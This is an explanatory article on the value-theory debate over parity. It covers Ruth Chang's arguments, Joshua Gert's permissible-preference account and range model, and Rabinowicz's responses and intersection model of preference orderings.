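# Joshua Gert's "Value and Parity" and his dispute with Ruth Chang

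## What is parity, and what did Gert and Chang disagree about?

Parity is a proposed relation between two things that are comparable in value, although neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argued that some hard comparisons call for such a relation. Her standard example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each surpasses the other in some respects, and there is no obvious overall verdict. Joshua Gert replied in "Value and Parity" (2004), accepting Chang's examples but denying that they require a new kind of value relation. The dispute belongs to value theory, the study of what makes things good or better. It also bears on rational choice because Chang, like many others, holds that nobody can justify a choice between two options unless they are comparable.

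### Covering values and the trichotomy thesis

The claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete until the speaker says in what respect. The answer might differ for creativity, chess and spelling. Chang calls this respect the "covering consideration", and Rabinowicz, in *Value Relations* (2008), also uses the name "covering value". Strictly, then, "better than" relates three things, as in "X is better than Y with respect to V". The covering value can include several qualities. Someone who compares two careers can let V be "goodness as a career" and mean only a list of salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family life. We name a covering value only to make sure that every comparison in an argument uses the same list.

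The trichotomy thesis holds that if two items are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. Length works the same way, since either one of two objects is longer or they are equally long, and Chang thinks this similarity is part of the thesis's appeal. Anyone who accepts the thesis must conclude that two items are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

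One could make the thesis true by definition, by using "incomparable" to mean that none of these three standard relations holds. Chang responds by imagining a theorist who recognises only "better than" and "worse than" and treats every other pair as incomparable. In overlooking equality, that theorist makes a real mistake, not just an odd choice of words. So people must already have a notion of comparability that does not depend on any fixed list of relations. Chang explains this notion using positive value relations, which describe how two items compare. "Better than" and "a whole lot worse than" are positive. "Not worse than" is negative, because it describes only how the items do not compare. Two items are comparable if some positive value relation holds between them, and incomparable if only negative ones do. This leaves open how many positive relations there are.

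Four diagnoses of the Mozart and Michelangelo case compete:

| Diagnosis | Does one of the three standard relations hold? | Are the two comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, but nobody can tell which | Yes |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which one holds | Yes |
| Incomparability | No | No |
| Parity | No | Yes |

Chang's case for the last of these is an argument by elimination.

### The small-improvement argument

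To show that sometimes none of the three standard relations holds, Chang uses an argument that Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used. Suppose someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with a career as a philosopher, and the details make it as plausible as possible that neither is better. Then suppose the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000. The improved legal career is better than the original one, but that does not seem to make it better than the career in philosophy. If the two original careers were equally good, it would be better, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So the original careers are not equally good, and by assumption neither is better.

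A sceptic might object that one career may be better, or the two exactly equal, without anyone being able to tell. Chang's first reply is a case in which a person tastes a coffee and a jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to her than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. Her own judgement has special authority here, and the sceptic would have to say that the truth about which drink tastes better to her is unknowable even in principle.

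The sceptic might accept this about drinks but not about careers or justice, where nobody has that authority. For those cases, Chang describes an appointments committee that must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in print. The members read everything, argue it through, consult opinion from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. On her account, they have positive evidence for that conclusion and do not merely lack evidence for the opposite one. Anyone who attributes the case to ignorance must then explain why careful judges are wrong so regularly. This does not quite settle the matter, because a careful committee can still be mistaken, and Chang claims only "some warrant" for its verdict. But the coffee and tea example is enough to support the bare claim that the three standard relations can all fail to hold.

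An abstract version of the argument doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. Suppose X and Y are very different careers, and that adding enough dollars to X would make it better than Y, while subtracting enough would make it worse. Assume also that adding one dollar can never change X from worse than Y to better than Y. Then some version of X between the two extremes, X\*, is neither better nor worse than Y. If X\* and Y were equally good, X\* plus fifty cents would be better than Y, and X\* minus fifty cents would be worse. But those two versions differ by only one dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so X\* and Y are not equally good either.

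### The chaining argument

Earlier users of the small-improvement argument stopped at this point and concluded that the items were incomparable, but Chang continues. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect of creativity. Mozart is plainly comparable with Talentlessi, because Talentlessi is worse. Chang's principle is that, between two very different items, such a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. So if Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the series to Michelangelo. Since the small-improvement argument has already ruled out the three standard relations between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other positive value relation must hold between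 them.

The argument needs only the principle about small steps. It does not assume that comparability is transitive, which would give the conclusion immediately, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo. Chang limits the principle to cases where one balances respects against each other. Her counterexample for other cases concerns two people whose well-being nobody can weigh against each other. By a rule familiar from economics, one state of affairs is then better than another only if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. If each state is written as a pair of numbers, one for each person, the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable under this rule. Raising the first number of the second state from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). This single small change produces comparability, so Chang allows real incomparability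 in a domain with such a rule.

A second difficulty is that a long series of small changes can introduce a new value. If a lawyer's salary climbs step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer also joins the upper class, so the later careers differ from the earlier ones in more than salary. Chang replies that she needs only one series without this problem, and that the sculptor series seems to be one.

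### Vagueness, and Elson's objection

Both arguments look like versions of the sorites, the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this enough times leaves a single grain. The reasoning goes wrong because "heap" is vague. If "more creative than" is also vague, Mozart and Michelangelo may just be a borderline case of it.

Chang replies that the two kinds of case differ in how people may settle them. Suppose Jack has to sort everyone into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile, and Herbert is borderline bald. Jack may toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack sorts Mozart as more creative than Michelangelo and Jill refuses to, they do disagree, and each can give arguments. The contrast is even sharper when the question is whether keeping a certain promise is morally better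 than bringing about great happiness, since nobody thinks a coin could decide that. Chang says such cases leave a "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question of how the items compare remains after any arbitrary ruling.

A defender of vagueness can point out that originality can be weighed against clarity in several acceptable ways, much as "bald" can be made precise in several acceptable ways. Chang answers that people also argue about the weights rather than simply stipulating them. She limits her conclusion to vagueness as philosophers had so far understood it, and leaves it to her opponents to describe another kind whose borderline cases stay open to substantive argument.

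The discussion so far concerns whether Mozart and Michelangelo are themselves a borderline case. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson considers vagueness further down the series. Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart while some middling sculptors fall on a vague border between "worse than Mozart" and "incomparable with Mozart". Chang's principle about small steps would then seem true for the same reason that one more pound never seems to make a person rich. Her treatment of vagueness does not exclude this possibility, so the chaining argument does not by itself rule out incomparability, though Elson grants that parity may still exist.

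### What Gert accepts and what he disputes

As Chang reports in her reply, *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Gert agrees that her cases are cases of neither ignorance nor vagueness. He also agrees that one cannot infer incomparability merely from the failure of the three standard relations. But he disputes that the cases call for a fourth positive value relation "of the same sort" as those three. In his article, he says he will defend the trichotomy thesis "at least in one important sense", namely that the three standard relations suffice to define any further positive relation anyone might want. He adds that he does not exactly deny parity, so long as it is derivative.

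Gert's central tool is the distinction between the choices a person is disposed to make, which reveal preferences, and the choices that person is disposed to regard as rationally permissible, which reveal valuations. Rabinowicz quotes Gert's passage on this distinction in *Modeling parity and incomparability* (2007). Two people can have the same information and standards, choose differently, and both be rational. Someone who prefers Mozart as an artist need not think that a friend who prefers Michelangelo has made a mistake. Gert accordingly takes "better" to mean roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". In Chang's hard cases neither choice is a mistake, and this can remain true even if one option is slightly improved.

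Chang had concluded from the possibility of parity that a chooser can take attitudes other than preferring X, preferring Y and being indifferent. Gert thinks these three attitudes are enough, provided we also ask which of them are permissible. His claim about value is less clear. He promises to defend the trichotomy thesis, that any two comparable items are related as better, worse or equally good. Rabinowicz points out that Gert's account ends by allowing comparable items to which none of these relations applies, which is to accept parity. On this reading, Gert's promise rests on a misunderstanding, and what he can defend is the claim that the three attitudes are sufficient. Chang likewise calls him "a comrade in arms", but objects that a definition in terms of mistaken choices would make "better than" exactly as derivative as parity. The two are therefore closer than Gert's promise suggests.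 They agree on the cases, and largely agree that there is something positive to say about how the items compare. They differ over whether parity has the same standing as being better, worse or equally good.

### Chronology

- **2002.** Chang publishes the argument by elimination in the journal *Ethics*. She describes it as half of the case for parity and leaves the positive account of the relation for other work.
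- **2004.** Gert's "Value and Parity" appears in the same journal. Besides the account of permissible choice it contains a formal model, in which a range of numbers stands for each item and the Range Rule determines which item is better.
- **2005.** Chang replies in *Ethics*, attacking both the attempt to explain parity away and the model. She already knows a draft by Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had presented his paper in Canberra in August 2004.
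- **2008.** Rabinowicz publishes the final version in *Theoria*. It keeps Gert's idea of permissible preference, replaces the ranges of numbers with whole preference orderings, and makes room for incomparability as well as parity. Its aim is to show that parity is conceptually possible, and it leaves the defence of Chang's chaining argument aside.
- **2015.** Gert returns to the subject, also in *Theoria*. He concedes that his first model had serious formal faults, offers an improved one, and now presents Chang's view, Rabinowicz's and his own as supporting one another.

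## Can parity be defined by which preferences are permissible?

Gert defines "better" as roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake", and Chang quotes his matching definition of "worse" as "not to be chosen", with the same qualification. These definitions allow cases in which neither choice would be a mistake. Gert thinks such cases are common, because people very rarely regard their own preferences as the only rational ones. He also holds that such cases can arise even among people whose standards are "perfectly precise".

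As Rabinowicz points out, Gert begins by assessing choices but then assesses preferences, which he understands as dispositions to choose. This understanding keeps the definition from being circular. If preferring law to philosophy meant judging law to be better, "better" would appear in its own definition.

### From permission to parity

A preference is required if lacking it would be irrational, and permissible if having it would not be. We can therefore define each value relation by listing the attitudes that are permissible towards the two items:

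| Relation | Permissible attitudes |
|---|---|
| X is better than Y | Only preferring X |
| X is worse than Y | Only preferring Y |
| X and Y are equally good | Only indifference |
| X and Y are on a par | Preferring X and preferring Y, and perhaps indifference too |

On these definitions, parity excludes all three standard relations. If preferring Y is permissible, then preferring X is not required, so X is not better. By the same reasoning Y is not better, and since indifference is not required either, the two are not equally good. But the absence of all three relations does not imply parity. If preferring X and being indifferent are both permissible but preferring Y is not, then none of the standard relations holds, and the items are not on a par either. Rabinowicz lists this combination as a logical possibility but warns that some logically possible combinations may have no real instances.

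Suppose Anna prefers the career in law, Ben prefers the one in philosophy, and both know what the careers involve. If neither is making a mistake, the careers are on a par. They are not equally good, because if they were, both Anna and Ben ought to be indifferent between them. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, everyone is required to prefer the improved legal career to the original, since it is the same career with more money. But Ben may still prefer philosophy to both. So the improved legal career is better than the original without being better than philosophy, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Gert gets this result using only preference and indifference.

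The preferences are between careers as careers, just as comparisons of value are always with respect to some covering value. The definitions also apply only to people familiar with the items. A student who has no idea what philosophers do is not irrational for failing to prefer the better career. Rabinowicz admits it is hard to say how much such a person must know. Nobody can know everything about a career, and if the person had to know how good each career was, the definition would be circular again. He cites C. D. Broad, who in 1930 considered defining the good as what a mind with an adequate idea of a thing's "non-ethical characteristics" would fittingly desire.

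### Gert's own wording

Gert never explicitly defines parity, but Chang finds two formulations that look like definitions. According to the simpler one, a person can choose either item without making a mistake, and this can hold "even if one of the items is slightly improved". The other formulation adds a third item, C. One could rationally choose either A or B, but A would need more improvement than B before one could rationally choose it over C. Suppose medicine is a better career than both law and philosophy. Philosophy would need an extra $10,000 a year before anyone could rationally choose it over medicine, and law would need an extra $30,000. Law and philosophy then fit the formulation if law is A, but not if philosophy is A. Chang objects that parity is symmetric, so the formulation favours one item arbitrarily.

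Rabinowicz finds a stricter condition on the same page of Gert's article as the simpler formulation. A and B are on a par only if the attitudes required or permissible towards A and any third item are the same as those towards B and that item. It follows that anything better than A is also better than B. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original one, so it would have to be better than the philosophy career too, but in Chang's example it isn't. Rabinowicz concludes that Gert must be mistaken and drops the condition. Gert may have been reserving the word "parity" for a special case, since Chang reports that Gert's numerical model uses it for items whose ranges are identical. The stricter condition isn't needed to describe Chang's examples, and the definition worth testing is the one in the table.

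### The fitting-attitude tradition

Gert's definition of "better" belongs to a tradition he does not mention, the fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be valuable is to be something one ought to favour. Rabinowicz traces this view to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that calling one good better than another means that it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. A. C. Ewing, John McDowell, David Wiggins, Allan Gibbard and Thomas Scanlon later defended versions of it. Different kinds of value correspond to different kinds of favouring. The admirable, for example, is what one ought to admire, and for "better" the relevant attitude is preference. Scanlon calls the view the "buck-passing account" because the reason to favour a thing comes from the features that make it valuable, not from a further property of being valuable.

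According to Rabinowicz, Gert's main contribution was to use permission alongside requirement. Earlier writers had always used requirement alone, even when their words were ambiguous. Gibbard, for example, wrote that the preferable thing is the one it would be "rational" to prefer. He must have meant "rationally required", because it can be rationally permissible to prefer either of two things, but they cannot each be preferable to the other. A theory that uses only requirement can define the three standard relations, but it cannot distinguish parity from other cases in which none of them holds.

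This use of permission fits Gert's wider theory of practical reason. In *Brute Rationality*, published the same year, he argues that a reason can justify an action without requiring it. The chance to save strangers can make it rational to accept a serious risk, but it is not irrational to decline. Similarly, the interest of philosophical work could justify giving up a lawyer's salary without requiring anyone to do so. This would help explain why both choices remain permissible when the salary is slightly higher.

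The analysis also faces an old difficulty, the wrong kind of reasons problem. If someone offered Anna a large prize for preferring a dull career, she might have a good reason to prefer it, but the career would be no better. The analysis must count only reasons that come from the items themselves, and Rabinowicz concedes that it is hard to say precisely which reasons these are. He also warns against reading "ought" morally, since people may be morally required to love neighbours who are not at all lovable. These problems affect the definition of "better" as much as the definition of parity, so they give no special reason to doubt that parity can be defined this way.

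### Incomparable items

Chang objects that Gert's formulations fit incomparable items as well as items on a par. If no positive value relation holds between two options, reason does not settle which one to choose, so neither choice is a mistake. A small improvement to one of them need not change this. The formulation with a third item also fits incomparable items, because one of them may need more improvement than the other before choosing it over C becomes rational. Chang suspects that Gert may be a "closet incomparabilist", someone who thinks that no positive relation holds in her hard cases. If so, he would be assuming the point in dispute.

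Rabinowicz replies by adding a fourth state of mind to Gert's account. Besides preferring one item, preferring the other or being indifferent, a person may have no preferential attitude towards the pair. An indifferent person is equally ready to take either item and chooses without difficulty, whereas a person with no preferential attitude typically sees reasons on both sides and cannot balance them. If she has to choose, she does so with the conflict unresolved. Rabinowicz counts two items as incomparable if having no preferential attitude towards them is required.

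John Broome asked Rabinowicz whether such a state is possible, since whatever people choose, they were in some sense disposed to choose it. Rabinowicz answers that "preference" here means a disposition to make a deliberate choice based on reasons. This meets Chang's objection, but only by moving away from Gert's talk of mistaken choices. Suppose that law and philosophy are incomparable and that a student has to pick one. Picking law would not be a mistake, but picking it because she judged that the reasons favored it would be. If the two careers are on a par, she may pick law on that basis too. So Chang is right that permissible choice cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, but permissible preference can.

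Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked why the absence of a preference has to be required for incomparability, and not just permissible. Rabinowicz replies, in part, that we do not call something undesirable merely because people are allowed not to desire it. He calls two items "weakly incomparable" when having no attitude towards the pair is merely permissible. On his broad definition, two items can be both weakly incomparable and on a par, if one may prefer either of them and may also have no attitude. Anyone who thinks that parity should exclude even weak incomparability can use his narrower category of items that are "fully on a par", for which opposite preferences are permissible but having no attitude is not.

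Finding examples of incomparability in this sense is the harder problem. It makes no sense to prefer a person to a state of affairs, or to be indifferent between them, but these belong to different categories. Within a single category, the most promising case Rabinowicz can find is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her children to save. Perhaps she ought not to decide by weighing reasons, but that prohibition seems moral rather than rational. When Rabinowicz returned to the subject in 2011, he listed the scarcity of examples as a real problem for his account, because one would not expect incomparability to be so rare. His reply to Chang therefore shows that parity and incomparability are distinct, but it leaves very few clear cases of incomparability if preferences are dispositions to choose.

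### Choosing what is good enough

Satisficing is the view that it is sometimes not a mistake to pass up the best option for one that is good enough. On Gert's definition of "better", this view contradicts itself. Chang does not accept satisficing, but she doubts that a definition alone can refute it. Her objection reflects a more general view, which she states but does not defend there, that how two things compare in value is a separate question from how a person should respond to them in choosing. She thinks any close connections between the two need substantive argument and do not follow from the meaning of "better".

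Rabinowicz replies with an example from Michael Slote, a defender of satisficing. A poor family arrives at a hotel looking for shelter, and the manager gives them an ordinary room that he considers good enough. He thinks the presidential suite is better, but does not prefer to give it to them. Rabinowicz sees two covering values in this case. The suite is better as accommodation, but the ordinary room may be at least as good as the suite for shelter, or on a par with it. The manager's preference concerns shelter, so he does not fail to prefer what is better in the relevant respect. Rabinowicz adds that other cases rest on confusing options with outcomes. Someone can hold that an option is as good as any other if its outcome is good enough, even if that outcome is not the best.

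This explains the hotel example, but it does not completely answer Chang's objection. A manager could say, without confusing two covering values, that the suite is better even as a shelter and that giving the family the ordinary room is still not a mistake. He may be wrong, but he does not seem to be misusing the word "better", although Gert's definition implies that he is. Rabinowicz claims only that many of the satisficers' examples can be explained in his way, and he calls his remarks sketchy.

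### Preferring without judging better

Another objection is that people who believe two items are on a par seem inconsistent if they prefer one of them. Ben believes that law and philosophy are on a par, so he denies that philosophy is better. Yet he prefers philosophy, and the relevant kind of preference rests on a comparison of reasons. He therefore seems to think both that the reasons for philosophy are stronger and that philosophy is not better. The problem would be worse if preferring an item involved judging it better, because Anna and Ben would then both be making false judgements, and it would be odd to call their preferences permissible. Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud raised the problem about consistency with Rabinowicz, who offers two replies in his 2011 paper.

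One reply is that the weights people give to different considerations are partly optional. Suppose, to simplify, that only pay and interest matter, and that we can score each career out of ten on both. Law scores 9 for pay and 5 for interest, and philosophy scores 4 and 9. If pay counts for 60 per cent, law gets 7.4 and philosophy 6.0. If pay counts for 40 per cent, law gets 6.6 and philosophy 7.0. Suppose both sets of weights are reasonable. Taking everything into account, Anna uses the first set and prefers law, while Ben uses the second and prefers philosophy. Ben can consistently say that the reasons for philosophy are stronger as he weighs them, but that someone else could justifiably weigh them differently. Since he knows that his weights are optional, he does not conclude that philosophy is better. If a small rise in the lawyer's pay lifts its score from 9 to 9.5, law's total on Ben's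 weights rises only to 6.8, so he still prefers philosophy.

Rabinowicz treats the different weights as grounds for permissible preferences. Preferring philosophy is permissible but not required, so it is definitely false that philosophy is better. It is definitely true that the careers are on a par, because the opposite preference is also permissible. The appeal to different weights may seem to bring back the idea that "better" is merely vague, but if it were, it would be neither true nor false that philosophy is better.

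In his other reply, Rabinowicz redefines preference. Like Gert, he had treated it as a single attitude towards two items. He now proposes that a person favours each item separately, to some degree, and prefers the one she favours more. Someone who admires Mozart more than Michelangelo need not have compared them. Her preference is the difference between two attitudes, so it does not appear to conflict with her belief that neither artist is better. Her admiration for each can still rest on reasons.

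This change also helps with incomparability. Rabinowicz does not assume that numbers can represent degrees of favouring, and he thinks that some degrees may be impossible to rank against each other. Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa both deserve admiration, but of such different kinds that there may be no permissible way to admire one more than the other or both equally. They would then be incomparable, even though both are people and no moral prohibition is involved. The change also helps explain transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Most philosophers regard this principle as part of what "better" means. It follows from the meaning of "greater" if preferences are differences in degree of favouring, but only from a requirement that rational people order their choices consistently if preferences are dispositions to choose.

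In exchange, Rabinowicz gives up the essential connection between preference and choice. He welcomes this, since it is unclear what choosing Mozart over Haydn would mean unless one is choosing what to hear or whom to rank first. A satisficing hotel manager could also agree that one ought to favour the suite more and still deny that it is a mistake to offer the ordinary room. But "better" then no longer means "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". The definition of parity that best withstands these objections keeps Gert's distinction between required and permissible attitudes but drops the idea of a mistaken choice, which he used to introduce it.

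## Can ranges of numbers represent items on a par?

Gert offers a formal model to show that the value relations fit together, since defining each one separately does not show this. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, gives each item a single number. One number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so the theory cannot represent parity. Gert instead gives each item a range of numbers, which represents all the strengths of preference one may rationally have for it. If the range is [2, 5], any strength from 2 to 5 is rationally permissible.

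Under the Range Rule, one item is better than another only if the bottom of its range is higher than the top of the other's. Even the weakest permissible preference for the better item is then stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the worse one. This fits the definition of the better item as the one people must prefer.

### Poison ivy and a dental filling

Gert's example, which Rabinowicz retells, concerns three discomforts: a week of itching from poison ivy, a day of the same itching, and the pain of a dental filling. Suppose their ranges are [1, 3] for the week, [4, 6] for the day and [2, 5] for the filling, with higher numbers for discomforts that one minds less. The day is better than the week because the lowest number in its range, 4, is higher than the highest in the week's, 3. The filling's range overlaps both others, so the filling is neither better nor worse than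 either. One person may rate the week at 3 and the filling at 2, and so prefer the week, while another may rate them at 1 and 5, and prefer the filling. Cutting the itch from a week to a day is therefore an improvement that does not make it better than the filling, as in the small-improvement argument.

Rabinowicz points out that Gert's reasoning here depends on the unstated assumption that two strengths are permissible together if each is permissible by itself. The exact numbers matter much less, since the rule uses only their order.

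Chang counts six ways in which two ranges can overlap, ignoring which item has which range. They can touch at a single point, overlap in part, share only their top, share only their bottom, coincide, or have one strictly inside the other. On the Range Rule, none of the three standard relations holds in any of these cases, unless both ranges are the same single number. Gert thinks the cases are too varied to count as one relation. He uses "parity" only for wide ranges that coincide, and "rough equality" for narrow ranges that coincide. Chang objects that the width of two ranges should make no difference if their relative position is the same.

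Gert's use of "parity" leads to the condition that Rabinowicz rejects as too demanding. If two items both have the range [2, 5], anything better than one must have a range that starts above 5, so it is also better than the other. In Gert's sense, the filling is not on a par with either the week or the day of poison ivy, although these are the pairs that resemble Chang's hard cases.

### Improving the filling

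The example works because the improvement is to the itch. Suppose a gentler dentist makes the filling slightly less painful. For the gentler filling to be better than the ordinary one, its range must start above 5. The whole range is then above [1, 3], the range for the week of poison ivy, so the gentler filling is also better than the poison ivy. A slight improvement has therefore made one of two very different discomforts better than the other, which the model was supposed to prevent.

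Chang proves that this happens with every overlapping pair. In each pair, one item's range reaches at least as high as the other's. An improved version of that item must have a range that starts above the original's top, so its range lies above the other item's too. This violates the improvement condition, which says that one can improve either of two items on a par without making it better than the other. Gert suggested to her by e-mail that an item might improve on its original in some way that the Range Rule does not cover. Chang answers that the rule was supposed to cover every comparison.

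The same fault appears in Rabinowicz's version with four holidays: a trip to Australia, a trip to South Africa, and each trip with a $100 bonus. The bonus makes each trip better than the same trip without it, but not better than a plain trip to the other country. Under the Range Rule, the range for each trip with the bonus must therefore lie entirely above the range for the same trip without it. If the top of plain Australia's range is at least as high as the top of plain South Africa's, then Australia with the bonus is better than plain South Africa. Otherwise, South Africa with the bonus is better than plain Australia. So no choice of ranges gives the intended result.

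Gert defended his ranges by comparing them to imprecise probabilities, but Rabinowicz shows that the rule fails for those too. Let A and B be claims about unrelated subjects, neither of which seems more probable, and let C be the claim that the next throw of a die will not be a six. A is slightly more probable than "A and C", and B is slightly more probable than "B and C". But as with the four holidays, A need not be more probable than "B and C", nor B more probable than "A and C".

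Adding a small bonus of $100 to a trip should raise both ends of its range a little, perhaps from [10, 30] to [11, 31]. These ranges overlap almost completely, but everyone should prefer the trip with the bonus, because however strongly someone values the plain trip, they should value it more with $100 added. A range gives the permissible strengths for one item but not which strengths for different items may go together. Rabinowicz later called the model too "atomistic" for this reason.

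### Comparing an item with itself

Another of Chang's proofs starts from the fact that every item is exactly as good as itself. If we compare a filling with the range [2, 5] to itself, the ranges are identical and the relation is equality. She concludes that identical ranges must always represent equality.

Rabinowicz replies that a person can have only one strength of preference for an item at a time. She may value the filling at 2 or at 5, but not at both at once, so she cannot prefer the filling to itself. She can only be indifferent, which makes the filling as good as itself however wide its range is. This matters because parity differs from equality in that no item is on a par with itself, as Rabinowicz (2009) notes in *Values Compared*.

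After Gert suggested denying that an item is as good as itself, Chang added another version of the proof, which uses a twin. Two exactly similar fillings have the same range and are surely equally good. Rabinowicz's reply does not cover this version, because a person can have different strengths of preference for two distinct fillings. On Gert's assumption that any permissible strengths may go together, she may value one at 5 and the other at 2. She would then prefer one filling to the other although they do not differ in any relevant way, which is irrational. The twin version therefore remains an objection to Gert's model.

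The twins example does not show that identical ranges always mean equality. A filling and a migraine might both have the range [2, 5] even though it can be rational to prefer either. The two pairs have the same ranges but different value relations, so no rule based only on ranges can classify both correctly.

Gert's assumption also makes equality between distinct items extremely rare. If two items share a range that contains more than one strength, one may value the first at the top of the range and the second at the bottom. They are equally good only if each has a single permissible strength, which Rabinowicz notes is seldom the case on Gert's view. Incomparability is even harder to represent, because any two strengths produce either a preference or indifference. An item could be incomparable with another only if its range were empty, and then it would be incomparable with everything. Gert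 could reply that he meant the model only for items that are all comparable.

### The Pareto Interval Rule

Chang asks whether a different rule could save the ranges. On her Pareto Interval Rule, one item is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and the ranges differ. This has the same form as the economists' rule that ranks states of affairs by whether anyone is better or worse off in them, with the two ends of a range in place of two people. Ranges that do not overlap still represent better and worse, and the six overlaps come out as follows:

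| How the ranges overlap | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They touch at one point | X [3, 5], Y [1, 3] | X is better |
| They overlap in part | X [2, 5], Y [1, 3] | X is better |
| They share only their top | X [2, 5], Y [1, 5] | X is better |
| They share only their bottom | X [1, 5], Y [1, 3] | X is better |
| One lies strictly inside the other | X [1, 5], Y [2, 3] | X and Y are on a par |
| They coincide | X [1, 5], Y [1, 5] | X and Y are equally good |

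Chang proves that this is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms. Three of them concern the ranges:

- If one range lies wholly above another, its item is better.
- Identical ranges represent equality, and no other ranges do.
- Turning a pair of ranges upside down turns better into worse.

The others are that "better than" is transitive, that parity is symmetric and satisfies the improvement condition, and that at most one of the four relations holds between any two items.

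Her proof first shows that a higher range never makes an item worse. Suppose that X, Y and Z have the ranges [3, 4], [2, 3] and [1, 2]. If an item were worse than another whose range ends where its own begins, X would be worse than Y and Y worse than Z, so X would be worse than Z. But X's range lies wholly above Z's, so X is better. Similar arguments cover partial overlap, a shared top and a shared bottom. These arguments leave 46 possible rules. When one range lies inside the other, it still does after the pair is turned upside down, so neither item can be better and they must be on a par. This result and transitivity together reduce the 46 rules to four.

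The three rules other than the Pareto Interval Rule all count two items as on a par when their ranges have the same top. Suppose that X has the range [2, 5] and Y has [1, 5]. Under these rules, a better version of X must have a range with both ends higher, such as [3, 6]. But any range that is better than X's is also better than Y's, so the improvement condition fails, which leaves only the Pareto Interval Rule.

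Gert rejects the axiom that items with identical ranges are equal, but this does not help him. If X and Y have the same range, an improved version of X has the same relation to both ranges. Since the improved version is better than X, a rule based only on ranges must also count it as better than Y. So identical ranges cannot represent a relation that satisfies the improvement condition, whether or not they represent equality.

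The new rule can handle the four holidays. Let Australia have the range [10, 30] without the bonus and [11, 31] with it, and South Africa [15, 25] without and [16, 26] with. Each bonus raises both ends, and the South African ranges stay inside the Australian ones. However, Rabinowicz considers a nearly identical rule and objects that it breaks the link between being better and being required to be preferred. One may value Australia at 29 without the bonus and at 12 with it, since the model allows both strengths together. It would then be permissible to prefer the trip without the bonus, even though it is worse.

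### Three juices

Chang has a further objection to her own rule. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A cocktail of any two might taste better than either alone but not better than the third, which tastes rather different. Under the Pareto Interval Rule, three juices on a par must have ranges that lie one inside another, such as [1, 9] for apple, [2, 8] for orange and [3, 7] for pineapple.

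Ranges can represent two of the cocktails without difficulty. The apple and orange cocktail could have the range [2.5, 9.5], which would make it better than both ingredients and on a par with pineapple. The orange and pineapple cocktail could have [3.5, 8.5], which would make it on a par with apple. But the range of an apple and pineapple cocktail must have a top of at least 9 to be better than apple and a bottom of at least 3 to be better than pineapple. Both ends are then higher than orange's, so the cocktail is also better than orange. Giving orange a different range only makes another juice the middle one. Chang calls this consequence "pair dictatorship", because two of the three items always dictate what is better than the third.

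The rule fails because a range has only two ends, so it supplies only two orderings. One item is better than another if it is at least as high in both orderings and higher in at least one. Leaving ties aside, a cocktail is not better than the juice it leaves out only if that juice ranks above it in some ordering. No single ordering can rank two juices above the cocktails that leave them out. If orange ranked above the apple-pineapple cocktail, and apple above the orange-pineapple cocktail, then orange would rank above apple and apple above orange, since each cocktail ranks above its ingredients. Three juices therefore need three orderings.

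The argument does not depend on the claims about taste, because the same structure arises wherever three considerations matter and nothing fixes their relative weights. Rabinowicz describes it with six items, taken from Peter Fishburn's work on orderings. The items could be careers scored for pay, interest and free time. K gets (4, 5, 5), L gets (5, 4, 5) and M gets (4, 4, 6). A career with (5, 5, 5) is better than K and L but offers less free time than M. One with (4, 5, 6) is better than K and M but pays less than L, and one with (5, 4, 6) is better than L and M but less interesting than K. If such gains and losses can leave careers on a par, pairs of endpoints cannot represent every case of parity.

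### Whole orderings instead of ranges

Rabinowicz's intersection model is built from permissible preference orderings, each of which ranks all the items. One item is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two items are equally good if every such ordering ranks them equally, and they are on a par if some orderings rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

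Two orderings are enough for the four holidays. One runs from Australia with the bonus to plain Australia, then South Africa with the bonus, then plain South Africa. The other puts both South African trips above both Australian ones. Each trip with the bonus ranks above the same trip without it in both orderings, so it is better. The orderings disagree about every pair that includes both countries, so these trips are on a par. The juices need three orderings, which run here from most to least preferred:

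| Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and orange | Apple and orange | Apple and pineapple |
| Apple and pineapple | Orange and pineapple | Orange and pineapple |
| Apple | Orange | Pineapple |
| Orange and pineapple | Apple and pineapple | Apple and orange |
| Orange | Apple | Apple |
| Pineapple | Pineapple | Orange |

Each cocktail ranks above both of its ingredients everywhere, but in one ordering it ranks below the juice it leaves out.

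The model also answers the other objections to ranges. Exactly similar fillings rank equally in every ordering, while a filling may rank above a migraine in some orderings and below it in others. Equality between distinct items need not be rare. An ordering may also leave some pairs of items unranked. Two items are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked relative to each other, though each can still be comparable with other things.

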